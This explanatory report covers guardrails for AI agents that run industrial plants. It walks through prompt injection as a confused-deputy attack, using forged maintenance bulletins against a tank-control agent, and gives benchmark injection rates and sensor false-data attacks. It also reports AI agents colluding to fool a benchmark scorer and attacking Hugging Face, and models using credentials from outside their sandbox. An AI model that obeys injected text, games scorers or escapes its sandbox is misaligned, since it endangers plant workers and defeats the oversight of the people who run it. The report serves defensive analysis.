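# Guardrails for AI agents that run industrial processes with little human supervision

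## How industrial plants are controlled and where AI agents fit in

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and water-treatment plants run largely under automatic control. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows. Controllers adjust valves, pumps and heaters in response, while a small crew of operators watches from a control room. Engineers call the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment operational technology (OT), as distinct from the office computing that handles orders and email. Some companies are now adding AI agents to their OT. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to interpret a situation, choose actions and carry them out through tools or control interfaces. In a plant, an agent might change a target temperature, restart a pump or respond to a fault.

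A mistake in an industrial plant can injure people or destroy machinery, so the guardrails around an AI agent are very important. A guardrail is any technical or organisational measure that limits what an agent can do or what can influence it. Examples in a plant include a mechanical stop on a valve and a rule that the shift supervisor must sign off every restart. AI companies often use the word more narrowly, for filters on what a chatbot reads or writes.

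### From the valve to the office network

The smallest unit of plant control is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published in 2023 by the US standards institute NIST, describes how it works. A sensor measures something, such as a temperature or a flow, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the setpoint, then calculates a correction and sends it to an actuator, such as a valve or a motor. The process responds, the sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats, within milliseconds in some loops and after minutes in others. One loop can also supply the setpoint for another. An AI agent can easily fit into this arrangement by changing a setpoint, as an operator or a higher loop would, and leaving an ordinary controller to move the valve.

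Engineers sort the equipment that runs these loops into levels, following a scheme called the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, gives a current version. Level 0 is the field equipment (sensors and actuators). Level 1 holds the local controllers, mainly programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run a stored control program repeatedly. Level 2 has the operator screens and the supervisory software for one process or production line. In a refinery or chemical plant, that software is usually a distributed control system (DCS), while a pipeline or water network spread over a wide area has a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database that records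 readings over months and years. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

These levels used to be much harder to cross. According to NIST, OT began as isolated equipment with proprietary protocols and has since adopted standard computers, operating systems and network protocols. Many control systems now have a link to the corporate network so that managers can follow production. An AI agent adds to the traffic between levels. If it reads the production plan at level 4 and the historian at level 3 to change a setpoint at level 1, anyone who can alter the plan or the historian has some influence over the valve.

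OT is also hard to interrupt. Rebooting a component, the standard fix in an office, is usually unacceptable in a continuous process, and a plant may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. An operator who distrusts an agent therefore needs a way to remove it while the plant keeps running.

A safety instrumented system (SIS) operates alongside all these levels. It uses separate sensors, logic and valves or switches to bring a plant to a safe state when the process crosses a limit, and it plays no part in making the product. Traditionally it had no connection to the ordinary control system, though NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate.

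### A storage tank

A single tank shows how the layers work together. It has a floor area of 10 square metres, overflows at a level of 5.0 m, and holds a liquid that must not spill. Liquid normally flows in and out at 0.04 cubic metres per second, so the level stays at 3.0 m. A PLC holds the inflow at its setpoint by moving the inlet valve. The level appears on the operator's screen, and an alarm sounds at 3.5 m. The SIS has its own level sensor and shut-off valve, and it closes the inlet automatically at 4.5 m, which engineers call a trip.

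An AI agent supervises the tank and may request any inflow up to 0.06 cubic metres per second. Suppose it requests the maximum and the outflow stays where it was. The level *h* then rises at a rate equal to the surplus flow divided by the area:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{Q_{in} - Q_{out}}{A} = \frac{0.06 - 0.04}{10} = 0.002 \text{ m per second}$$

The trip is 1.5 m above the normal level, and 1.5 divided by 0.002 is 750 seconds, or twelve and a half minutes.

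| Level | Event | Time after inflow rises to 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | Normal operation | 0 s |
| 3.5 m | Alarm on the operator's screen | 250 s |
| 4.5 m | Independent trip closes the inlet | 750 s |
| 5.0 m | Overflow, if the trip fails | 1,000 s |

Every device in this sequence works correctly. The agent's request is within its permitted range, the PLC delivers the requested flow, and the sensors are accurate. The tank still reaches the trip point because an inflow of 0.06 is harmless for two minutes but dangerous if it continues for twenty. A cap on each request is a useful guardrail, but it doesn't limit how long the request stays in effect.

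The operator has 500 seconds between the alarm and the trip, a little over eight minutes, to notice the alarm, work out the cause and cut the flow. That time depends on the outflow. If the outlet pump stopped while the inflow stood at 0.06, the level would rise at 0.006 m per second and reach the trip in 250 seconds, leaving the operator under three minutes between the alarm and the trip.

### Three kinds of industrial AI

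The simplest kind, an advisory model, takes in plant readings, calculates a better way to run the process and shows the operator the result. At the tank, it might suggest an inflow of 0.045, which the operator could enter or ignore. An advisory model is not strictly an agent, because it does not carry out its own suggestions.

The German chemical company Evonik described a working example in November 2026. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios, using physical models checked against real plant data. They then trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second, while the original calculations could take hours. Evonik calls these grey-box models because they combine known physics with learned patterns. The company did not train the models on its historical data alone because that data covers only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, and some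 states have never occurred.

A learned controller goes further and acts on the plant directly. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for each outcome, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that score well. Once trained, it takes in numbers and outputs numbers. For the tank, it would receive the level and the flows every few seconds and return a new inflow setpoint. People can't read its reasons from it or give it instructions in words.

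Language-model agents are the newest kind. A large language model reads text, which may include sensor values, work orders, manuals and messages, and then calls tools by sending structured requests to other software. One tool might query the historian and another might change a setpoint. These agents are attractive because they can handle a wider range of tasks. A learned controller for the tank can only run the tank, whereas a language-model agent could also read the outlet pump's maintenance history, notice that the pump is due for service and propose a lower inflow for the afternoon.

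Vyas and Mercangöz at Imperial College London built an agent of this kind and tested it on two tasks (*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, 2025). In the first, it had to plan a route from a fault back to normal operation through a map of permitted plant states. A checker rejected invalid plans and returned the reason, and the agent tried again. On 180 randomly generated maps of 4 to 25 states, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five retries. In the second task, the agent set the power of two heaters on a laboratory rig and held the target temperature about as well as a conventional controller. Both language models are long out of date, and the rig is far simpler than a refinery. The design is probably a more lasting contribution than the results. The language model proposes an action, and other components simulate and check it. If no proposal is acceptable after a set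 number of attempts, a conservative fallback or a person takes control.

### Which threats apply to which kind

All three kinds depend on sensor readings, so a false reading can mislead any of them. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 3.0 m, an advisory model will recommend the wrong inflow, and a learned controller or a language-model agent will set it. All three also depend on data stored earlier. Someone can poison this data, altering it so that later decisions go wrong, long before the plant malfunctions.

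An advisory model can cause harm only through a person, who may or may not catch the bad advice. The model can also go wrong without an attacker. CISA and its partners warn of drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the plant changes and stops resembling the data it was trained on. An operator who has followed the model's good advice for a year has little reason to suspect that the advice has become unreliable.

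A learned controller reads no text, so it is not exposed to text-based attacks. The serious threat is tampering with its numerical data. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists altered observations among the most studied attacks on such systems, and the changes are typically too small for people or monitoring software to detect. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) shows that altered plant records can also lead an engineer to compute a controller that makes the process unstable. That paper covers controllers calculated from recorded measurements without trial and error, but a simulator built on falsified records would pass the fault to a controller trained in it in much the same way.

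Language-model agents carry all of these risks and add others that come from the text they read. The best known is prompt injection, in which an outsider hijacks the agent by placing instructions in content it reads. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026), a survey of industrial AI, describes it as especially dangerous where language models generate commands, diagnose faults or run automation. Text written in good faith can also mislead an agent. For example, a shift note asking for more inflow may have been right when it was written but wrong two days later, and the agent may have no way to tell who wrote it.

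An AI agent that is good with language can still miss a faulty sensor. The Swedish research institute RISE let AI agents monitor a simulated timber-drying kiln, diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. etn.se's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* reported in November 2026 that a moisture sensor gradually drifted from the true value and none of the models identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged and no alarm went off. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, said that an agent's tools determine both how much it can see and how much harm it can do.

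| Kind of AI | What it takes in | What it can change | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory model | Readings and plant records | Nothing directly; a person acts on the advice | False readings, poisoned training data, drift |
| Learned controller | Numerical readings | Setpoints or actuator positions | False readings, poisoned training data or simulator, drift |
| Language-model agent | Readings, documents, messages, tool results, its own memory | Whatever its tools allow | All of the above, plus prompt injection, unverified or outdated instructions, poisoned documents and memory |

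Some products do not fit into one row. The Finnish firm Rotomate sells a language-model agent that reads vibration data and manufacturers' maintenance documents, then writes a diagnosis and a proposed repair. According to etn.fi's *Seuraava askel ennakoivassa kunnossapidossa on tekoälyinsinööri*, a person confirms every decision. The product therefore has the authority of an advisory model but is exposed to the threats that reach a language-model agent through text. It is safer to classify a system by what it reads and what it can change than by how it is labelled.

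### Where deployment stands in late 2026

The clearest case of AI in direct control of a large plant is the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, owned by the state oil company Aramco. In October 2025, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa announced that several learned controllers were running the plant's acid gas removal (Yokogawa, 2025). This step uses a liquid amine to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas, and it consumes a lot of steam. Yokogawa trained and evaluated the controllers on a simulator of the plant, then introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process.

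The controllers work through the plant's existing control system. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade account of the project, reports that the underlying safety and interlock functions remained intact. An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks an unsafe action, such as starting a pump against a closed valve. Likewise, the tank's trip at 4.5 m works the same way regardless of who or what chose the inflow.

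Yokogawa reports 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam, about 5 per cent less electricity, and far fewer manual interventions by operators. These are the company's initial figures, published while a detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa cautiously defines its autonomous AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". The controllers were trained in a simulator, so their ability to do this presumably depends a good deal on how accurate the simulator was.

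Honeywell's project at Borouge, a plastics producer in Abu Dhabi, is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 Borouge announced that it had completed a proof of concept for AI-run operations in live production at its Ruwais site. The company said the technology could raise efficiency by up to 20 per cent, reduce downtime by 20 per cent and lower operating costs by up to 15 per cent, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026). In June Honeywell (2026) launched the product used in the trial, Experion Cognition, which makes recommendations and automated decisions, and set its commercial release for the third quarter. Borouge was then still assessing whether to extend it to more plants.

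Honeywell reports that in pilots, the product predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead. For the tank, a warning that early could double the operator's time to respond. Honeywell also says the system can help less experienced staff run a plant as a veteran would, and let each operator take on a wider range of responsibilities. Both aims are understandable when experienced operators are retiring, but they also mean that the person who has to step in when the AI fails may know the plant less well and have more of it to watch.

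Evonik's advisory models are in live use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Evonik says they save around 6 per cent of steam per unit of product. That figure is better supported than usual because the company's researchers published the method and the result in a journal in October 2026. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reports the finding as an average 6 per cent drop in daily steam use after operators at one distillation process received the dashboard in late 2024. This is an association over time, so other changes at the plant may account for part of the drop. Operators still make every adjustment, but Evonik is developing automatic transfer of the models' results into the control system, which would turn an advisory model into a controller without changing the model.

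The same company is more cautious with a newer technology. In April 2026, Evonik and Imubit (2026) began a trial in Singapore of models that learn process behaviour from plant data. The trial is open-loop, meaning that the results go to operators and engineers, not directly to the equipment. The partners want to review the trial before considering whether to go further.

Language-model agents remain mostly on the office side of the plant. According to CISA and its partners, language models typically operate at levels 4 and 5, using data exported from the OT network, and predictive models at levels 0 to 3. The agents that the automation company Emerson (2026) announced on 1 December fit that pattern, helping engineers with process simulations and refinery planning at a user's direction. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* similarly concludes that agents across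 the market coordinate work and recommend actions far more than they control machinery.

Vendors plan to give agents more direct control of equipment. Sight Machine (2026), which sells AI software to manufacturers, starts its agents in a mode where they only analyse and recommend, and lets the customer later give them direct control of specific settings. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* reports that Schneider Electric, Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents in October 2026 that will "recommend or initiate" corrective actions, while staff keep control of critical decisions. Most of the risk in that plan comes from letting agents initiate actions, and much will depend on which decisions count as critical.

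Evidence from Finland suggests that plant owners are in less of a hurry. The IT company Advania surveyed the market for OT networks there and found that AI has very little independent authority in running them. Timo Lindfors, who heads its network business, told the trade site etn.fi in November 2026 that he knew of no Finnish OT site where AI changes how the network operates without human approval. This is one supplier's knowledge of its market, and it concerns managing the networks that connect the equipment rather than controlling the process, but his reasons would apply to both. Customers want to know what the AI proposes to do, why, and at what risk, and many critical sites already require a second expert to check a change made by a human. Lindfors wants AI to meet the same standard and to present a plan for reversing each change before making it. He expects companies to start with tasks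 whose failures they can contain and to loosen the limits as results come in.

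## What counts as hijacking an agent

An AI agent is hijacked when an outsider causes it to use its own legitimate access for the outsider's purpose. Accidents do not count, because no outsider's purpose is involved. An outsider is anyone without authority to order the action in question, which can include an employee. A contractor who may file work orders but may not set flows is an outsider with respect to the tank's inflow. Most of the people whose words the agent reads cannot change a setpoint themselves. The maker of the tank's outlet pump, for example, can publish a maintenance bulletin but cannot control the inlet valve. To hijack the agent, an outsider needs no password to the control system, because the agent already has access.

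### The confused deputy

Computer scientists have long called this pattern the confused deputy. Someone gets a program to use its legitimate permissions to do something that person isn't allowed to do. In the textbook example, a shared compiler, which turns source code into runnable software, has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user who is allowed to run the compiler but not to write to that file asks the compiler to save its output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The mistake was to check the compiler's permission instead of the user's, since the user chose the file.

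Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) point out in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* that an agent under prompt injection re-creates this problem. Suppose a forged bulletin leads the tank's agent to request an inflow of 0.06 cubic metres per second. The PLC receives a request from a recognised agent, over the usual connection and within the permitted range, with nothing in it to show that a forgery prompted it.

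There is a close parallel in office software. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an AI coding assistant read a documentation page containing hidden instructions, then sent pieces of code and a secret access key to an outside address. The assistant's default settings allowed it to contact that address, and the attacker needed no access to the developer's computer.

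### Why language models are exposed

A conventional controller receives measurements and setpoints on separate inputs. A false flow measurement can make the tank's PLC apply a wrong correction, but it can't change the setpoint.

A language model has no such separation. The software around it assembles a single text from the company's standing instructions, the operator's request, descriptions of the available tools, and any documents or tool results the agent has fetched. The model processes this text as one sequence. Developers label the parts and train models to give the operator's words priority, but following the labels is a learned tendency that can fail. According to Help Net Security, the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, concludes that training improves resistance but does not give sufficient protection.

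Telling the agent to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would not work either. Maintenance manuals are mostly instructions, and an agent restarting the outlet pump should follow the manufacturer's restart sequence. The agent has to judge which instructions apply to its task, and a forger can write one that seems to apply.

### Where outside text enters a plant

An agent that helps to run a plant may read text from many people and systems.

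| Channel | Who can write to it | Why an agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance bulletins and manuals | Manufacturers and distributors | To learn limits, procedures and known faults |
| Work orders and shift notes | Employees, contractors, other software | To find out what is out of service and why |
| Equipment labels and names | Installers, or anyone who can edit the equipment register | To identify a pump in a photograph or a list |
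| Tool descriptions | Suppliers of the tools | To decide which tool to call, and how |
| Messages from other agents | Agents run by the plant or its suppliers | To divide and coordinate work |

Tool software is easy to overlook because the plant installs it on purpose. Help Net Security reports that a July 2025 update to Amazon's coding assistant added a prompt with instructions to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Amazon issued a patch two days later. An update to the software that connects an agent to the historian could also add unwanted text.

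An outsider who deceives one agent can influence others through the messages it sends them. A maintenance agent with no access to the inlet valve might read a forged bulletin and turn it into a work order. The tank's agent would then receive the forger's instruction from another agent inside the plant, with no sign of where it originated.

### Three cases at the tank

In the simplest case, a forged bulletin contains an instruction to run the inflow at its maximum. The agent opens the bulletin to look up the pump's service interval, finds the instruction and requests an inflow of 0.06. With the outflow still at 0.04, the level reaches the trip in 750 seconds. This is hijacking, and it is also prompt injection because an instruction in the text caused it.

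Now suppose the forged bulletin contains no order but gives the outlet pump's capacity as 0.06 when the pump can move only 0.04. The operator has asked for as much throughput as the equipment allows, so the agent raises the inflow to 0.06, expecting the outflow to match, and the tank fills as fast as before.

Supplying the false number counts as hijacking because the forger uses the agent's access for the forger's own purpose, which is all the definition requires. The forger gives no improper order, but neither did the user in the compiler example, who supplied only a file name. A learned controller can therefore be hijacked through its measurements, without prompt injection. Some people would call this deception and keep the word hijacking for cases where the agent's goal changes.

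The distinction affects the choice of defence. A filter that searches documents for suspicious instructions would find none in the second bulletin, but comparing the stated capacity with the pump's measured flow would show that it is false. This comparison would also catch a manufacturer's typing error, which is not hijacking because no outsider intended the result.

In the third case, a genuine operator tells the agent to hold the inflow at 0.06 while the outlet pump is stopped, and the level reaches the trip point in 250 seconds. The order is harmful, but it is not hijacking, because the operator has the authority to set the inflow and could have done the same from the control screen. Better checks on who is giving the order would not help, so the plant needs limits that apply to everyone.

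An exception is an operator who gets the agent to change an alarm limit that the agent can change but the operator can't. The operator is an outsider for that action, and the agent is a confused deputy. The same is true of an impostor who gives orders in the operator's name.

### Failures with other causes

Someone who steals an agent's credentials can send commands without involving the agent. In October 2026 the coding service OpenCode told some users that access keys for outside AI providers had leaked, and users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which relays an analysis by an expert at the security company BeyondTrust, says that a compromised or misled agent looks much like a stolen service account in an access log, but acts faster. Replacing the keys stops a thief but not a hijacked agent,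 which would receive the new keys and keep reading the same bulletin.

An agent's honest error doesn't count as hijacking, because no outsider is using the agent. The agents at the simulated timber kiln that missed a drifting moisture sensor were not hijacked, and neither is an agent that follows an outdated shift note.

An agent can also pursue its assigned task in ways that nobody authorised, as happened on a large scale in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages and worked together to find a way to fool the automated scorer. This search led them to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

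METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents that joined did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. These counts are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

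The incident differs from hijacking because no outsider set the agents' purpose, which grew out of the tasks OpenAI had given them. The agents also went beyond their legitimate access, whereas a hijacked agent can do its damage entirely within its permissions. A plant that screened every document for forged instructions could still have agents that behave this way.

One agent used the message board to send hundreds of assignments to other agents, though it had no authority over them. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Collusion is a better description of this than hijacking, because most of the other agents seem to have been looking for a way around the scorer already. An agent that abandoned a legitimate task because another agent told it to would be much closer to having been hijacked.

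Developers test for this behaviour separately from prompt injection. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), and most could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1 per cent. The improvement is large, but a plant owner can infer little from it about how either model would handle a forged bulletin.

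### How the October 2026 guidance classifies injected actions

On 16 October 2026 NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's current name for AI in general. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator set on their task or the controls that ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it.

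An action caused by prompt injection therefore counts as instructed and falls outside the definition. The wording is odd, since the operator never gave the instruction, but the agencies sensibly want to separate an agent that departs from its task by itself from one that an attacker is steering. The attack on Hugging Face is an example of the first, while the bulletin containing an order is an example of the second and remains an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

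The false number is harder to classify. The forger didn't tell the agent to do anything, and the agent was trying to do what the operator had asked. It probably isn't a control incident, because the agent never breached its limits, but the word "uninstructed" in the definition isn't enough to settle the question.

The agencies give unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators as one example of a control incident. If the tank's agent exceeded its limits and opened the inlet valve, that would count as a control incident if it acted without outside influence, but not if a forged instruction led it to do so. The operator would see the same rising level in both cases.

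Security companies have criticised this boundary. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga calls the exclusion of injected actions a blind spot. The executive also objects that the agencies wrote mainly for AI developers, although other organisations were among the victims of recent incidents. According to Lebanon24, the BeyondTrust expert argues that the distinction is hard to apply because investigators rarely know an agent's intent when an incident begins. Both companies sell security services, but BeyondTrust's objection is convincing for a plant. The tank's operator has 500 seconds between the alarm and the trip, and should use them to cut the flow and remove the agent, whatever the cause.

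The cause matters more afterwards. Investigators have to trace a hijacking to the text that caused it and find every other agent that read that text, whereas after a control incident they have to check other agents running the same model or working under the same limits. They can tell the two apart only if the plant recorded what the agent read as well as what it did.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

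Most tests let an agent work on an ordinary task, place an instruction in something it reads, and count how often it does what the attacker wanted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such test. The security company Gray Swan collected 85 records of coding and personal agents at work and chose points where a malicious outsider could realistically insert text. It then replayed each record from that point with an inserted instruction written by an attacking AI. That AI had been trained against Anthropic's Claude models, so comparisons between developers need caution.

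Two benchmarks from late 2026 report how often attacks succeed against agents without added defences. *INFUSE* (2026) covers 40 tasks. On average, 19.6 per cent of its attack runs succeeded when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4 per cent succeeded under a stricter automated check. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses subtler injections, which tamper with the user's task instead of telling the agent to abandon it.

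| Model | Benchmark | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | *INFUSE* | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | *INFUSE* | 12.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | *INFUSE* | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | *Beyond Instruction Override* | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | *Beyond Instruction Override* | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | *Beyond Instruction Override* | 17.4% |
| GLM-5 | *Beyond Instruction Override* | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *Beyond Instruction Override* | 11.1% |

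The rates of the two benchmarks are not comparable because the attacks differ. *INFUSE* found that newer or more capable models do not consistently resist attacks better. GPT-5.4 had a lower rate than GPT-5, but GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the three OpenAI models, had the lowest of all. This may be because a weak model also fails at the attacker's task.

These models are all at least a generation behind the strongest ones available in December 2026, which may well resist hijacking better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

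A low rate per attempt can still mean a high risk over time, because an outsider can usually try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. Within ten attempts the figure was 33.6 per cent, and within a hundred it was 63 per cent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the expected figures would be:

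$$1-(1-0.047)^{10} \approx 38\% \qquad 1-(1-0.047)^{100} \approx 99\%$$

The measured rate after a hundred attempts is far below 99 per cent. The most likely explanation is that some situations are very hard to attack and others quite easy, so an average is a poor predictor for any particular agent.

Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 also support this. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1 per cent. An agent that works old control software by looking at the operator's screens may therefore be much more vulnerable than one with a few narrow tools, even if both use the same model.

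Attackers who adapt to a defence do even better. Aljumaily and colleagues cite research in which such attackers defeated 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

Very little of this testing concerns industry. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) found no earlier work on how injection affects the industrial documents that language models produce. They gave five models synthetic paperwork for six jobs, including maintenance orders, quality reports and summaries of chemical hazards. Of 3,000 injections, 65.1 per cent succeeded, but most of the successes were against four models that were old or small. Against the fifth, a version of Claude Sonnet, injections succeeded in 10.7 per cent of trials.

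Instructions to override the task never worked against Sonnet. In one purchasing job, the model noticed an embedded instruction to change a quoted price, ignored it and flagged it for the reader. But instructions to replace a correct value with a false one succeeded 45 per cent of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction. That is a serious problem for a plant, because correcting values is one of the main reasons manufacturers issue bulletins. The test did not cover bulletins that simply state a false number, with no instruction to change anything.

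Aljumaily and colleagues came closer to plant control, since one of the 12 tools in their test environment changes setpoints. Two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family attempted the attacker's action in 64 and 84 per cent of attack runs across all the tools. Both models are far weaker than anything a company would now choose for a new agent, and neither was connected to a real or simulated process. Neither study measured how often a current model would let a forged bulletin change the inflow of a tank.

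## False sensor readings and how to check them

A false sensor reading can mislead any controller, with or without AI, while a forged bulletin can mislead only an agent that reads text. If the tank's level reading stays at 3.0 m while the tank fills, the operator also sees 3.0 m on the screen and has no reason to object to the inflow.

### Four properties of a reading

Suppose the agent receives a message that the level in a tank is 3.0 m. The agent can safely rely on the message only if it came from the tank's level sensor, nobody altered it on the way, it is recent, and the level really is 3.0 m. Until the plant has checked all of this, the message is an unverified input.

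| Property | How it can fail at the tank | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Another device sends a level in the sensor's name | A digital signature |
| Integrity | A device on the network changes 4.2 m to 3.0 m | A digital signature |
| Freshness | An old message giving 3.0 m arrives again | A signed counter or time stamp |
| Truth | The sensor is stuck, or someone has tampered with it | Other sensors, physical laws, a manual measurement |

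The sender signs a message by using a secret key to compute a short code from its contents. If anyone changes a digit, the code no longer matches. A counter or time stamp inside the signed message lets the receiver detect an old message that someone has resent. Encryption alone protects less, since it mainly hides the reading from eavesdroppers, who may still be able to record the message and resend it later.

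A valid signature doesn't establish that the reading is true. A stuck sensor with a valid key will send correctly signed messages that contain the wrong level. Tampering can have the same effect. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, point out that an attacker may physically interfere with a meter, and this happens before any signature is computed. Many level sensors also send their reading as a plain electrical current, which a PLC converts into a digital message. The reading can then be signed at the PLC at the earliest, so the signature doesn't protect the wire leading to it.

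Many plants lack even the signatures, for reasons that Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) give in *SoK*, a survey of research on industrial intrusion detection. Industrial equipment can stay in service for up to 30 years, and much of it is hard to update and has too little processing power for cryptography. On newer equipment, the extra traffic and delay can strain a network that is already busy. Researchers have proposed add-on devices that authenticate messages between old machines, but hardly any are sold ready-made.

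### Faulty and falsified sensors

A faulty sensor gives a wrong value because of wear, dirt, damage or poor calibration. Someone who falsifies a reading can choose the value, keep it within the normal range, change several readings together and pick the moment. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, designed test disturbances with this in mind. Many of them stay within each instrument's normal range, so they don't trigger ordinary high or low alarms.

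The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) give this form of sabotage as one motive for their research in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. Meanwhile, Stuxnet replayed readings recorded during normal operation, so operators saw nothing wrong on their screens. Having the controller sign its readings would not have exposed the replay, because Stuxnet was running on the controller.

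When an alarm first sounds, operators and software often can't tell a fault from a falsified reading. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes two detectors on a water-treatment testbed where a few motorised valves occasionally failed. The researchers did not count alarms about these failures as false, because the detectors can't distinguish natural causes from attacks. That seems right for a plant too, since a tank can overflow just as easily with a broken sensor as with a falsified one. Whether the cause is a fault or an attack matters more when engineers choose the checks, because some checks work only if sensors go wrong independently.

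### Redundancy and voting

The simplest check is to measure the same thing more than once. If a tank has two level sensors and they disagree, the operator knows that one is wrong but not which. With three, the control system can take the middle value. If the true level is 3.5 m and the sensors read 3.49, 3.51 and 3.00, the system uses 3.49 and reports the third sensor for repair.

If each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at a given moment, and the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong together is:

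$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

That is about one in 3,400, compared with one in a hundred. But this figure holds only if the sensors fail independently. Three sensors of the same model may share a design fault, and three sensors connected to the tank through the same pipe will all give wrong readings if it gets blocked. If the sensors share a network, an outsider who can alter messages on it may be able to falsify all three readings, and needs to falsify only two to decide the vote.

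Engineers can reduce this risk by using different types of sensor, such as a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank and a radar gauge at the top, and wiring them to different controllers. It also helps to tell the agent when a sensor has dropped out, so that it can hold the inflow steady until someone has checked the sensor. An agent that receives only the selected value, such as "3.49 m", can't take the disagreement between sensors into account.

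### Checks against physical laws

The level in a tank depends on what flows in and out, so the flow meters provide a check on the level sensor. Urbina and colleagues use this relation for a tank on a water-treatment testbed. In steps of one second it becomes:

$$\hat{h}_{k+1} = \hat{h}_k + \frac{Q_{in} - Q_{out}}{A}$$

*ĥ* is the predicted level, the *Q*s are the measured flows and *A* is the floor area. The residual is the difference between the reading and the prediction.

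Suppose the level reading freezes at 3.0 m while the inflow is 0.06 cubic metres per second and the outflow is 0.04. The predicted level rises from 3.0 m by 0.002 m every second. If the check allows a difference of 0.05 m between the predicted level and the reading, it raises an alarm after 25 seconds. The ordinary alarm at 3.5 m would never sound, because it uses the frozen reading. The operator then has 725 seconds before the independent trip, which has its own sensor, closes the inlet.

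Other checks use invariants, which are rules that should always hold in normal operation. Lamberts and colleagues give the example of a tank whose inlet valve should never be open once the tank has reached its maximum level. Software can extract such rules from records of normal operation, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

Checks such as flow balances are better done in conventional code than left to the agent. A few lines of code can repeat the calculation every second, and text in a forged document can't influence the result. A capable language model can also work out a flow balance, but the agents at the simulated timber kiln missed a drifting sensor even though they had plenty of data.

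### Slow drift

The flow balance also has a weakness, because flow meters are never exact. If the tank's two meters together can be wrong by 0.003 cubic metres per second, the predicted level can drift from the true level by 0.0003 m per second. At that rate, the check would raise a false alarm in under three minutes.

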